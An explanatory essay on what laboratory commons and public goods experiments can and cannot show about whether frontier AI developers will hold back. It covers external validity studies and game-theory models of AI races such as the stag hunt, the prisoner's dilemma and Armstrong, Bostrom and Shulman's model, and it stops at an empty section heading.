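# What laboratory cooperation experiments can and cannot show about restraint among AI developers

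## Commons games and the argument from them to AI developers

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if everyone acts that way. Fishing fleets that share a stock of cod face one, as do farmers who pump from the same groundwater. For about half a century, economists, psychologists and political scientists have built small versions of these dilemmas in laboratories, usually with real money at stake, to find out when people take less than they could.

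A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, build the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each gains by moving fast, but if fast development also carries risks that fall on everybody, they might all do better if they all slowed down. Students in a laboratory sometimes manage to limit what they take from a shared pool of money, so perhaps rival developers can show restraint too. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what the students did and under what rules.

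### The games

Ostrom (2005) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which everyone ends up worse off than necessary if they all follow their short-term incentives. Elinor Ostrom was a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on how people govern shared resources. Two families of experiments are relevant here.

In a public goods game, players choose how much money to put into a pot that benefits everyone in the group. Suppose four players have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among them. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing. If all four do this, each goes home with $10, but each would have had $20 if they had all contributed everything.

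In a common-pool resource game, players draw on a shared resource whose yield falls as total use rises. It is hard to exclude people from such a resource, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. It is also hard to exclude people from a public good, such as a safe street, but one household's use of it leaves no less safety for the neighbours.

Either game can be one-shot, meaning the players choose only once, or repeated, meaning they face the same choice again. In a repeated game, what one player does in one round can change what the others do in later rounds. If everyone knows which round is the last, a purely selfish player has no reason to hold back in it. Everyone can foresee this, so there is no reason to hold back in the round before it either, and the same is true of every earlier round. The argument fails when nobody knows which round is the last. Economists describe that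 case with a continuation probability, δ, the chance that the game goes on to another round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a δ of 0.9 means ten rounds on average. When δ is high, a selfish player may hold back now to protect later earnings.

### Eight players and a shared pool

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) challenged the common assumption in political theory that people cannot make a credible promise to resist a strong temptation unless an outside authority enforces it. They tested this assumption with an eight-player commons game.

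In each round every player receives the same number of tokens, 10 in some sessions and 25 in others, and divides them between two markets. Market 1 pays a flat 5 cents a token. Market 2 is the common pool, and its payout depends on how much all eight players put in. The instructions refer only to markets, not to fish or timber. Players get the formula and a table for looking up their earnings, and after each round they learn the group's total but not who put in what. A session runs for 20 to 30 rounds.

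Write $e$ for a player's tokens, $x_i$ for the number that player $i$ puts in the pool, and $X$ for the total from all eight. The pool produces $23X - 0.25X^2$ cents, and each player gets a share in proportion to tokens put in. Earnings in cents are therefore

$$u_i = 5(e - x_i) + \frac{x_i}{X}\left(23X - 0.25X^2\right) = 5(e - x_i) + x_i(23 - 0.25X).$$

In the second form, each token in the pool earns 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token in the pool. When the pool holds only a few tokens, each earns far more than the 5 cents available elsewhere. Once the total passes 72, each earns less than 5 cents, and past 92 each loses money.

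Here is one round in which each player has 10 tokens. The half tokens keep the arithmetic symmetrical. EconPort's *Investment Game*, an entry in an online economics handbook, also gives 4.5 tokens per player as the group's best choice.

| What the players do | Total in pool | Cents per pool token | Earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay out | 0 | none | 50 |
| All put in 4.5 | 36 | 14 | 90.5 |
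| One puts in 10, seven put in 4.5 | 41.5 | 12.6 | 126 for the one, 84 for the others |
| All put in 8 | 64 | 7 | 66 |
| All put in 10 | 80 | 3 | 30 |

The third row shows the dilemma. The player who goes from 4.5 tokens to 10 gains about 36 cents. The other seven lose about 6 cents each, or about 43 cents together, so the group is poorer. The rules don't make the first player pay for the others' losses.

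If everyone reasons selfishly, the total rises to 64 tokens. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing their own choice alone. When the other seven players put in 8 tokens each, the eighth earns 66 cents by also putting in 8, and 65.75 cents by putting in 7 or 9. The equilibrium is the same whether each player has 10 tokens or 25, because having more tokens doesn't change what the next one earns in either market, but it does let players exceed the equilibrium by much more.

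These payoffs also determine how large δ must be for restraint to last. Suppose all eight players settle on 4.5 tokens and plan to return to 8 for good as soon as anyone cheats (a grim trigger). A cheat earns 126.25 cents once and 66 in every later round, while a player who keeps to the plan earns 90.5 every round. Keeping to the plan is worthwhile if δ is at least (126.25 − 90.5)/(126.25 − 66), or about 0.59. With 25 tokens a cheat can take more, and the threshold rises to about 0.72. The real sessions had a two-hour limit that the players knew about, so the prediction for purely selfish players was still a total of 64 tokens in every round.

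Researchers score these games by the surplus a group earns over Market 1. A group scores zero percent if it does no better than it would by ignoring the pool, and 100 percent if it invests the optimal 36 tokens in the pool. The selfish equilibrium scores about 40 percent (128 cents of a possible 324). When people could neither talk nor punish, groups whose members had 10 tokens each averaged 37 percent, as Ostrom reports. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each averaged −3 percent, which means they earned slightly less than they would have by ignoring the pool.

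*Appropriating the Commons* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002) gives a baseline of 21 percent from the same research programme, apparently also for the 25-token game. It is unclear why the two figures differ, but both are well under 40 percent. The paper also lists average totals for the final round, which were 60, 63 and 70 tokens in the 10-token game and 63, 64 and 78 in the 25-token game. By the end, most groups were close to the selfish prediction, and none was near 36.

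So the baseline groups showed almost no restraint. The popular summary that people cooperate more than self-interest predicts is true of public goods games without talk or punishment, where players start out generous and drift down towards the selfish level. In commons games, however, Ostrom (2009) points out in *Beyond Markets and States* that groups at first earn well below what self-interest predicts and slowly rise to that level.

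The baseline does not prove, though, that the players were coolly self-interested, since hardly anyone put in the predicted 8 tokens. Instead, players put in more until the yield collapsed, cut back, and put in more again once it recovered. Asked afterwards, many said they had put in more if the pool had just paid over 5 cents a token and less if it had not. EconPort mentions others who did the opposite because they expected everyone else to rush in. The swings themselves reduce earnings. A group that alternates between 50 and 78 tokens earns an average surplus of 79 cents a round, while a group that stays at the average of 64 earns 128. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) describes a simulation in which Peter Deadman gave artificial agents similar rules of thumb. The simulation produced the same swings and the same gap between the 10-token and 25-token games, which suggests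 that clumsy adjustment can produce a good part of the overuse even without greed.

Overuse also does not show that most players were selfish. Falk and colleagues work out what happens if many players are fair-minded, meaning that they dislike unequal outcomes and dislike being behind more than being ahead. Such a player holds back when the others do, but takes extra when the others take too much, as a kind of revenge. In the eight-player game, a single pure egoist is then enough to rule out every outcome in which all players behave alike and do better than in the selfish outcome. If a quarter of people are egoists, only about one random group in ten has none. Better outcomes in which players behave differently from one another are possible, but they require at least five of the eight to be fair-minded and to have an unusually strong dislike of being ahead. On this account, a fair-minded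 majority can still overuse a commons if it has no means of dealing with the selfish minority.

Groups given such means did much better, even though the formula for earnings from the two markets stayed the same. Talk alone raised the yield, and groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines came close to the maximum.

### Restraint, and things that look like it

For a frontier developer, restraint means giving up speed or profit to lower a risk that others share. A company might have the chips, data and staff ready for a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model, but wait two months so that its security team can finish protecting the model against theft. It might keep a finished model off the market, even though customers would pay for it, because the model is too useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Or it might move fifty engineers from making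 the next model more capable to checking whether the present one behaves as intended, and accept that the next one will be late.

A developer can do each of these things for reasons other than restraint, and the result looks the same from outside. A training run may wait because the chips have not arrived, a model may stay unreleased because running it costs more than customers will pay, and engineers may be moved because big corporate buyers want a more reliable product. A reasonable test is whether the developer would have made the same choice if the risk to everyone else had been zero. If so, the choice is ordinary business. Many real decisions will be mixtures, and then only the part beyond ordinary business counts as restraint. If a run slips by ten weeks and the data centre needed seven of them anyway, the restraint is three weeks. A company that stops because a court orders it to has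 shown no restraint, since it could not lawfully have carried on.

At the selfish equilibrium of the 10-token game, each player keeps two tokens out of the pool, but only to protect their own return. A developer that holds back a faulty model to save its own reputation is also acting in its own interest. Neither is showing restraint, which means holding back more than self-interest requires.

That point is easy to find in the laboratory because the experimenter wrote the payoff formula, but nobody has such a formula for an AI company. A delay that a developer announces as a safety measure may be one, but outsiders have to judge that from the company's motives and alternatives, which are partly hidden.

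### The argument

With these terms in place, the inference from the laboratory to the industry has three premises:

1. Laboratory groups in a social dilemma restrain themselves under certain conditions, above all when the players can talk and can choose their own penalties.
2. Those conditions can hold among frontier developers.
3. The remaining differences between laboratory groups and frontier developers do not reverse the result.

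So restraint among frontier developers is to be expected, or is at least possible.

The first premise is well supported. Janssen, Lindahl and Murphy (2015), in *Advancing the understanding of behavior in social-ecological systems*, sum up decades of commons and public goods experiments, which show that non-binding communication increases cooperation and that people will pay to penalise those who take advantage. But the premise holds only "under certain conditions". In the baseline games, which lack those conditions, the restraint disappears, at least in the commons version. Anyone who argues from these experiments to AI companies must therefore rely on the rules of the game and cannot appeal to a general human tendency to share.

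That makes the second premise important, particularly the word "can". Saying that rival developers do meet, talk and agree on penalties, in a form similar to what the laboratory groups had, is a stronger claim than saying they could, and it requires evidence about the industry.

The third premise usually decides whether an argument from analogy succeeds, and here the differences between the two cases are substantial. Developers may be racing for a prize, whereas the students shared a pool. There are few developers, their stakes are enormous and unequal, and the decisions are made by companies rather than individuals. Rivals may be unable to see what the others are doing, and a bad enough outcome may leave no second round. Janssen and colleagues give a reason for care even within the study of natural resources. Most early designs left out conditions that real users face, such as how visible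 other people's actions are and who holds power over whom, and an arrangement that works for one resource can fail badly for another. Some differences, however, could make restraint easier for developers than it was for eight strangers at computer terminals.

One could draw two very different conclusions about AI developers from commons games. The strong conclusion is that frontier developers will restrain themselves, or probably will. The weak conclusion is that self-interest does not rule restraint out.

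The weak conclusion is a reply to the argument that each developer gains by racing and therefore every developer will race. The experiments are good evidence that this reasoning is false as a general law about social dilemmas, because the players had a private incentive to take more and under some rules they took less. Clear exceptions are enough to refute a general law, so it matters little here whether the players were students or how large the average effect was. Someone could still reply that the law does hold for companies with investors, so the weak conclusion still depends on the third premise, though much less heavily.

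The weak conclusion can also be reached without experiments. The calculation with δ shows that even entirely selfish players can sustain restraint if the game is likely enough to continue and they can detect cheating. This argument should stay separate from the experimental one, because the players in the experiments sustained restraint by different means. The theory usually relies on a grim trigger, the threat to abandon cooperation for ever. Ostrom found that her players instead scolded cheats, sometimes fined them, and carried on. Some of these responses may depend on people not being entirely selfish.

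Exceptions to a law are not enough to support the strong conclusion. We also need to know how many groups restrained themselves, by how much, and how far each difference between students and developers shrinks the effect. A difference that halves the effect leaves the weak conclusion intact but may undermine the strong one. An experimenter can also run dozens of groups and report a good average even if some groups came near the optimum and others ruined the commons. There is only one group of frontier developers, and the average would not show which kind it is.

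## How well laboratory cooperation predicts behaviour elsewhere

External validity is how far an experimental result holds for other people and settings. A commons experiment produces several kinds of result, and one can hold outside the laboratory while another does not. It measures the level of cooperation, for example that groups earned 37 percent of the possible surplus. It can also show whether changing one rule, such as letting the players talk, raises or lowers that level, which is the direction of a treatment effect. Finally, it ranks individuals by how much they hold back. If Anna took less than Ben in the game, perhaps she also takes less when they both fish.

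The argument about AI developers relies mainly on direction, because its first premise is that talk and self-chosen penalties make groups hold back more than they otherwise would. The strong conclusion, that developers probably will restrain themselves, also depends on the level of restraint. Ranking plays no direct part, because nobody proposes using scores in a commons game to decide which heads of AI companies to trust.

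Most studies that compare behaviour inside and outside the laboratory measure whether the people who cooperate more in one also cooperate more in the other, because it is fairly easy to observe the same people twice and compute a correlation. These studies are indirect evidence. If people's play does not predict what they do elsewhere, the game is probably not measuring a stable disposition, and an argument from the game has to rest on the situation it puts people in.

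### Direction without size

Much of the debate about external validity asks too much of experiments, according to Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. They start from a formula that treats an outcome as the product of all its causes:

$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N)$$

Here $Y$ could be a group's restraint, $X_1$ how much its members can talk, and the other $X$s everything else that matters, such as the stakes and what each player can see. An experimenter changes $X_1$ and holds the rest at their laboratory values. The size of the effect carries over only if two demanding conditions hold: talk adds the same amount whatever the other variables are, and twice as much talk has twice the effect. The direction carries over only if more talk always changes restraint in the same direction, and moving the other variables to their real-world values does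 not reverse it.

A laboratory result can be wrong about the size of an effect but right about its direction, or it can be wrong about the direction too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that talk raises restraint from 20 to 60 on a scale of 100 in the laboratory, and that high stakes outside it cut all restraint to a quarter. Talk then raises restraint from 5 to 15 outside. The laboratory figures are four times too high, but talk still helps. Now suppose instead that talk helps only when players can check each other's promises, and otherwise lets a cheat mislead the others. If promises can be checked in the laboratory but not outside, the laboratory result could be the same even though talk would do harm outside.

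Field results sometimes reverse laboratory findings, and Kessler and Vesterlund describe two such reversals from research on auctions. Theory and laboratory tests both indicated that charities raise more money from an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, than from other methods, but field studies found that they raise less. The laboratory games had assumed that everybody takes part, but real donors stayed away.

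In the other case, laboratory sellers earned more from sealed bids than from a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody buys, but a field study found the opposite. The price fell by around one or two percent of its maximum every second in the laboratory, and by about five percent a day in the field. When Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica made the price fall more slowly in a laboratory, sellers there also earned more from the Dutch auction.

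Both reversals came from a difference in the rules, which an experimenter could have built into the game, and not from the artificial setting of a laboratory. Kessler and Vesterlund know of no case in which the differences critics usually cite, such as the presence of an observer, reversed an effect. This is only partly reassuring for anyone applying laboratory results to AI developers, because most of the differences between students and developers are also of the first kind, concerning incentives or information.

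### Levitt and List's critique, and Camerer's reply

In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List questioned whether laboratory findings apply outside the laboratory. They focused on games that measure social preferences, such as generosity and a taste for fairness. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) lists the complications Levitt and List raised: scrutiny by the experimenters, a lack of anonymity, context, stakes, the kind of people who take part, and artificial limits on choices and time.

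The eight-player commons game differs from situations outside the laboratory in several ways. The players know that researchers are recording every choice, and may behave better because of it. The sums at stake are small. The setting is abstract, so players' choices aren't shaped by debts on a family boat or an old quarrel with the next village. Players can only divide tokens, whereas an AI developer can also lobby a government or hire away a rival's staff.

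Selection is the subtlest problem because random assignment does not solve it. If an experimenter randomly divides volunteers into groups that can talk and groups that cannot, the comparison shows how talking affects volunteers. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, point out that the result applies to other people only if they would respond in the same way. If sociable people sign up more often and also respond more to talking, the experiment overstates the effect for everyone else. Experiments with executives bring the sample closer to the people who run AI companies, but they still sample individuals rather than companies.

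Levitt and List's critique of laboratory experiments is narrower than its reputation suggests. They doubted that the size of laboratory effects would carry over to other settings, but they wrote, in a passage that Kessler and Vesterlund quote, that "it is likely that the qualitative findings of the lab are generalizable". Al-Ubaydli and List likewise argue that laboratory experiments are good for finding the direction of an effect but poor for estimating its size precisely.

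Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist, replied that the features on the list matter less than Levitt and List suggested, and that an experimenter who worries about one of them can usually change it. He also saw no evidence that experiments built to mirror a particular setting fail to predict behaviour there. For looser comparisons, he counted more than 20 studies with good agreement between laboratory and field and only two with very different results, according to the blog post *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024).

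Camerer also made a more radical claim, that external validity is irrelevant to experiments meant to find general principles and matters only for those meant to guide policy. Kessler and Vesterlund object that a principle is general only if it applies in other places with similar features. Even if Camerer is right, his exemption doesn't cover arguments about what Anthropic or Google will do, because those are forecasts about a particular setting.

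### The same people in two places

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, for three sessions at the London School of Economics. In one session the participants played seven one-shot games, including a four-player public goods game. At the end of the last session each person collected £30 in notes and coins, walked out and met a research assistant. The assistant asked for help with two boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or asked for a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

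Only one of 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than the two or three that chance alone would produce. Participants' decisions in the different games correlated with one another quite well, so they had not been playing at random.

Each situation had only 44 to 73 people, so the study could easily have missed weak correlations (with 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant). Carrying a box is also not much like sharing a commons. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a public goods game measures how cooperative a person is in general. The researchers did not test whether talk would help a group of rivals, so the result has little bearing on that question.

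The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Those studies had slightly better results, with 39.7 percent of the correlations statistically significant and an average correlation of 0.14. A correlation of that size means that behaviour in the game accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour outside it. Camerer's tally looks more favourable, but it measures something different. A laboratory study and a field study can find the same average level of giving even if the people who give most in one are not those who give most in the other.

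One response is to make the game more like the behaviour it is meant to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, did this with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split some money with a passive recipient. Giving in the standard game had a correlation of 0.21 with donations to a charity collector in a university square. The correlation was slightly lower when a charity replaced the recipient. It rose to about 0.58 when participants also had to earn the money first, and to 0.65 when they handed it over face to face.

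None of these changes made the game better at predicting whether the same people would look into volunteering. So making a game more like a particular situation improves its predictions only for that situation, and it is hard to guess beforehand which feature will matter. The order in which the researchers added the features may have affected how much each seemed to contribute.

### Climate action

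Voluntary climate action is closer to the AI case, because everyone benefits but only whoever acts gives something up. Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020), in *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action*, gave 135 people in Heidelberg €10 each and let them spend any part of it on retiring European emission permits, which reduces actual emissions. The same people then made ten decisions in public goods games with different group sizes and returns. In some games, a contribution was worth more or less to the contributor than to the other members.

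The table gives the correlation between permit spending and contributions in six of the ten games. The third column shows how much each member receives, on average, when someone contributes a euro.

| Group size | Same return for contributor and others? | Average return per member | Everyone | Students | Non-students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 15 | Yes | 10 cents | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 15 | No | 10 cents | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
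| 12 or 15 | No | 15 cents | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 12 or 15 | Yes | 20 cents | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| 3 (the standard game) | Yes | 40 cents | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Yes | 80 cents | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.07 |

The standard game did not predict permit spending to a statistically significant degree. Two other games did, though only weakly, and both shared three features of real climate action: a huge group, a tiny return to each person and uneven benefits. Goeschl and colleagues conclude that a game predicts better when its structure resembles the real situation, but the evidence is thin. Across the whole sample, the large-group games with equal returns did no better than the standard one, and the difference between correlations of 0.14 and 0.20 could easily be chance. There were only 43 students, one of whom the researchers excluded as an outlier, and no correlation for the non-students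 was significant.

The averages in the two tasks were fairly close. People contributed 34 percent of their money across the ten games and 27 percent to the climate. But the games were poor at predicting which people would give to the climate, so comparing only the averages would make the games seem more predictive than they were.

### Fishers who share a real commons

The most encouraging result comes from people whose livelihoods depend on a shared resource. Gelcich, Guzman and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring External Validity of Common Pool Resource Experiments*, studied 85 small-scale fishers on the coast of Chile, where the main target is a shellfish called loco. Fifty-five belonged to six unions, each with exclusive rights to an area of seabed. The researchers chose unions that managed their areas either well or badly, judged by criteria such as compliance with union rules and the state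 of the catch. The other thirty fishers belonged to no union and fished in open-access waters.

Five fishers from the same community played together for 20 rounds, anonymously and without talking. Each had a quota of 100 loco per round and could take up to 50 more. Every extra loco a fisher took reduced the catch of each of the other four by half a loco, a total loss of two. If everyone took the full 50 extra, each fisher ended the round with 50 loco instead of 100. Earnings came to roughly a day's income.

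Members of the well-run unions cooperated a great deal, members of the badly run ones significantly less, and the non-union fishers not at all. The researchers also tried a weak outside penalty for exceeding the quota, too small to deter a purely selfish player. Under this penalty, only members of the well-run unions limited their catch until the end of the game. *Shifting strategies* (Hidalgo, Gelcich and colleagues, 2025) later sorted the same 85 fishers by strategy, such as never cooperating or cooperating when others did. The mix of strategies explained the differences between the groups only when the outside penalty was in force.

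Six unions is a small sample, and other studies of people who share a natural resource disagree. Gelcich and colleagues knew of four earlier tests of commons experiments. Two found that play matched behaviour outside the experiment, and two did not. Goeschl and colleagues mention a later study of Colombian fishers that found no significant link.

The Chilean study also compared groups, whereas the London one compared individuals, and this may be why its game predicted behaviour outside the laboratory. The fishers knew that the other players came from their own community, so, unlike students playing with strangers, they could draw on what they already expected of one another. The researchers did not assign anyone to a union, so the results cannot show whether good unions made their members cooperative or were good because their members already were.

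The difference matters a lot for AI developers. In a typical well-run union, a committee reports every month on harvesting plans, finances and compliance with quotas, and penalties rise for repeat offences and can end in expulsion. The state grants the union its exclusive area, approves its management plan and can punish poachers. If rival developers had all of these arrangements, the well-run unions would be a reasonable guide to how they might behave. Without them, the non-union fishers are a closer comparison. They understood the advantages of joint management, but some wanted to fish without limits, some did not want to bear the costs, and some could not organise themselves.

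## Shared resource or race for a prize

In the eight-player commons game, a player who uses slightly more of the resource earns slightly more money. If everyone has 4.5 tokens in the pool and one player raises that to 5.5, that player's earnings rise by about 8 cents from 90.5 cents, and the other seven lose about a cent each. In a race with a single prize, by contrast, two runners who tie might split the prize, but one who finishes half a step ahead takes all of it, so a tiny shortcut can be worth as much as a huge one.

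Competition among frontier developers has features of both a shared resource and a race. A bad accident at one company could turn customers and governments against all of them, so they share a reputation that each can damage. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) also describes compliance with ethical guidelines for AI research as a social dilemma, and notes that the guidelines often lack effective enforcement. But developers also want to be first, whereas participants in the commons experiments were not competing to finish first.

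### Four possible games

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. The game they are in depends on how each ranks the four possible outcomes. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs, and higher is better.

| Game | Both restrain | Restrains alone | Races alone | Both race | What a selfish developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Races, whatever the rival does |
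| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Whatever the rival does |
| Deadlock | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Races, and is glad that both do |
| Harmony | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Restrains, whatever the rival does |

The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. The numbers for the game come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Deadlock and Harmony are not dilemmas, because selfish developers end up with the outcome they jointly prefer. Deadlock can still be terrible for everyone else if the developers gain from racing while the public bears the risk.

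Trust can lead selfish developers to restrain in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only makes racing safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, formalizes this difference. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival restrains. With the stag hunt numbers, restraint is worth $3p$ and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so a selfish developer restrains if $p$ is above one half. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, restraint is worth $2p$ and racing is worth $3p + (1-p)$, which is always one more, so a selfish developer races whatever $p$ is.

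Changing the payoffs helps too. If the reward for joint restraint in the stag hunt doubles from 3 to 6, a developer needs only a 20 percent chance that its rival will show restraint for restraint to be worthwhile. Askell and colleagues list four changes to the payoffs alongside greater trust: a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss for whoever cooperates alone, a smaller reward for cheating, and a worse result when both cheat. They think such changes explain why drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, lawsuits and wary customers have made careless development expensive for them. AI companies face the same pressures, but probably weaker ones.

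### When danger changes the game

Racing looks less attractive if it might cause a catastrophe that also hits the racer. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out how dangerous the race must be to change from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work.

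Their model has two countries, one of which is certain to build AGI first. The first gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If both develop at the same pace, each has a half chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. Acceleration by either country costs both of them $c$, which stands for the shared danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

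in expected prize money and pays $c$. If the gain is larger than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt. For example, if being first is worth 100 more than being second and the slower country's chance falls to 0.2, acceleration gains 30. A shared cost of 10 leaves the two in a prisoner's dilemma, while a cost of 50 puts them in a stag hunt.

Even then, each country accelerates if it expects the other to, because one accelerating country creates the whole danger and holding back would no longer make anyone safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. If it added enough, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that races, and the game would be Harmony.

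The model is about countries, and a company might assign $c$ a lower value. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't lose more than it can pay, so it may give too little weight to the worst accidents. A danger large enough to put two governments in a stag hunt could therefore leave two companies in a prisoner's dilemma.

A philosophy teacher who writes as ikaxas gets a similar result from a starker model in the 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Each side either builds superintelligence or doesn't. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. The winner gets $W$ if its AI stays under control, and the loser then loses the same amount. With probability $q$ the winner loses control of its AI, and both get the disastrous payoff $D$. Building alone is then worth $(1-q)W + qD$, which is below zero whenever

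$$q > \frac{W}{W + |D|}.$$

Suppose winning is worth 100 and doom is worth −900. At a 5 percent chance of doom, building alone is worth 50, so each side is tempted to build and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, building alone is worth −100, so neither side wants to build if the other refrains. But if the other builds, staying out is worth −260 and joining in is worth −180, so mutual racing is stable, as is mutual restraint. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a 10 percent chance of doom, or at 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good.

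The post is a reply to people who think an agreement is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that the chance of doom would have to be "well north of 50%" before deterrence could work. That is true only if doom is about as bad as winning is good. One commenter suggests this might be the case for some leaders, since a powerful AI could save them personally from ageing and death. The thresholds depend on what the people in charge believe and want, and outsiders can't measure either very well. According to the post, though, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more.

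Outsiders also cannot tell whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt by watching them race. Selfish developers race in a prisoner's dilemma, and they also race in a stag hunt if they expect their rivals to. The difference would show only if a rival credibly promised to hold back, because selfish developers would then hold back too in a stag hunt but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

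Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that there is a dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast is not clearly good for a developer even from a selfish point of view. If she is right, developers are closer to Harmony and are racing by mistake, and better information might slow them down without any agreement. Her argument seems more plausible for a reckless training run than for an ordinary product release, because a model better than a competitor's brings in customers whether or not a catastrophe follows years later.

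### Several developers and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1-s$.

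The model also has a setting for how much teams mind losing to one another, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, $e$. It is the same for every team. When $e$ is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take $n$ teams that don't know how skilled anyone is, themselves included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance at

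$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if that fraction is above 1. With two teams and both $\mu$ and $e$ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. The teams gain nothing from this, because they all cut safety equally and each is as likely to win as before. If enmity between the two teams falls to one half, both choose full safety, and the dilemma disappears.

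Although the winner takes everything in this model, a small shortcut brings only a small gain, because nobody knows who is ahead and a slight improvement in one team's score rarely decides the race. A shortcut matters even less when differences in skill have a larger effect on the score ($\mu$ is large). Uncertainty about the outcome makes a race more like a commons. When two developers can see that they are nearly level, a little extra speed is worth far more. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk rises when teams know one another's skill, from one half to two thirds in the two-team example.

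*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later economic model, replaces the fixed trade-off between skill and safety with a limited budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI and above which firms race even though the expected value of reaching it is negative. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that they race because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions to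 build it. The critical number also matters for policy, because giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at that number, and with few firms it can make the race safer.

According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In a commons, selfish players respond to another player's restraint by taking more. Suppose all eight players in the token game put in the selfish 8 tokens, and one of them cuts back to 4. The pool now pays better, so a selfish neighbour's best response is to go from 8 tokens to 10, which offsets part of the first player's restraint. Slowing down in a race can ease the pressure on everyone, so the change from a commons to a race can also favour restraint.

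Whether more rivals mean more danger seems to depend on how the danger arises. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. In this model, only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be stable, and adding players reduces the recklessness.

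### What a slight lead is worth

All of these models assume that being first brings a large prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the ikaxas post quotes, thinks that a country a few months behind on AGI might be behind permanently. If that is right, $A - B$ in the RAND formula is enormous, and the game can become a stag hunt only if the shared danger is enormous too.

Askell and colleagues are less sure about the advantage of being first. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and learn what regulators will allow, and in some industries these benefits outweigh those of going first. The race may also have no end, with developers competing for temporary leads that each bring a few good months of sales. They would still hurry, particularly when the leaders are close together, but losing one round would not ruin any of them.

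So far the gaps have tended to close. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes a consistent pattern in which open models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best closed ones within months. But it adds "for now", because the leading firms are trying to protect their methods from imitators. The evidence also concerns today's products, and a developer who believes that AI will soon do most AI research might expect the next lead to last. That developer would race for it even if every earlier lead had vanished within half a year.

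### A race in the laboratory

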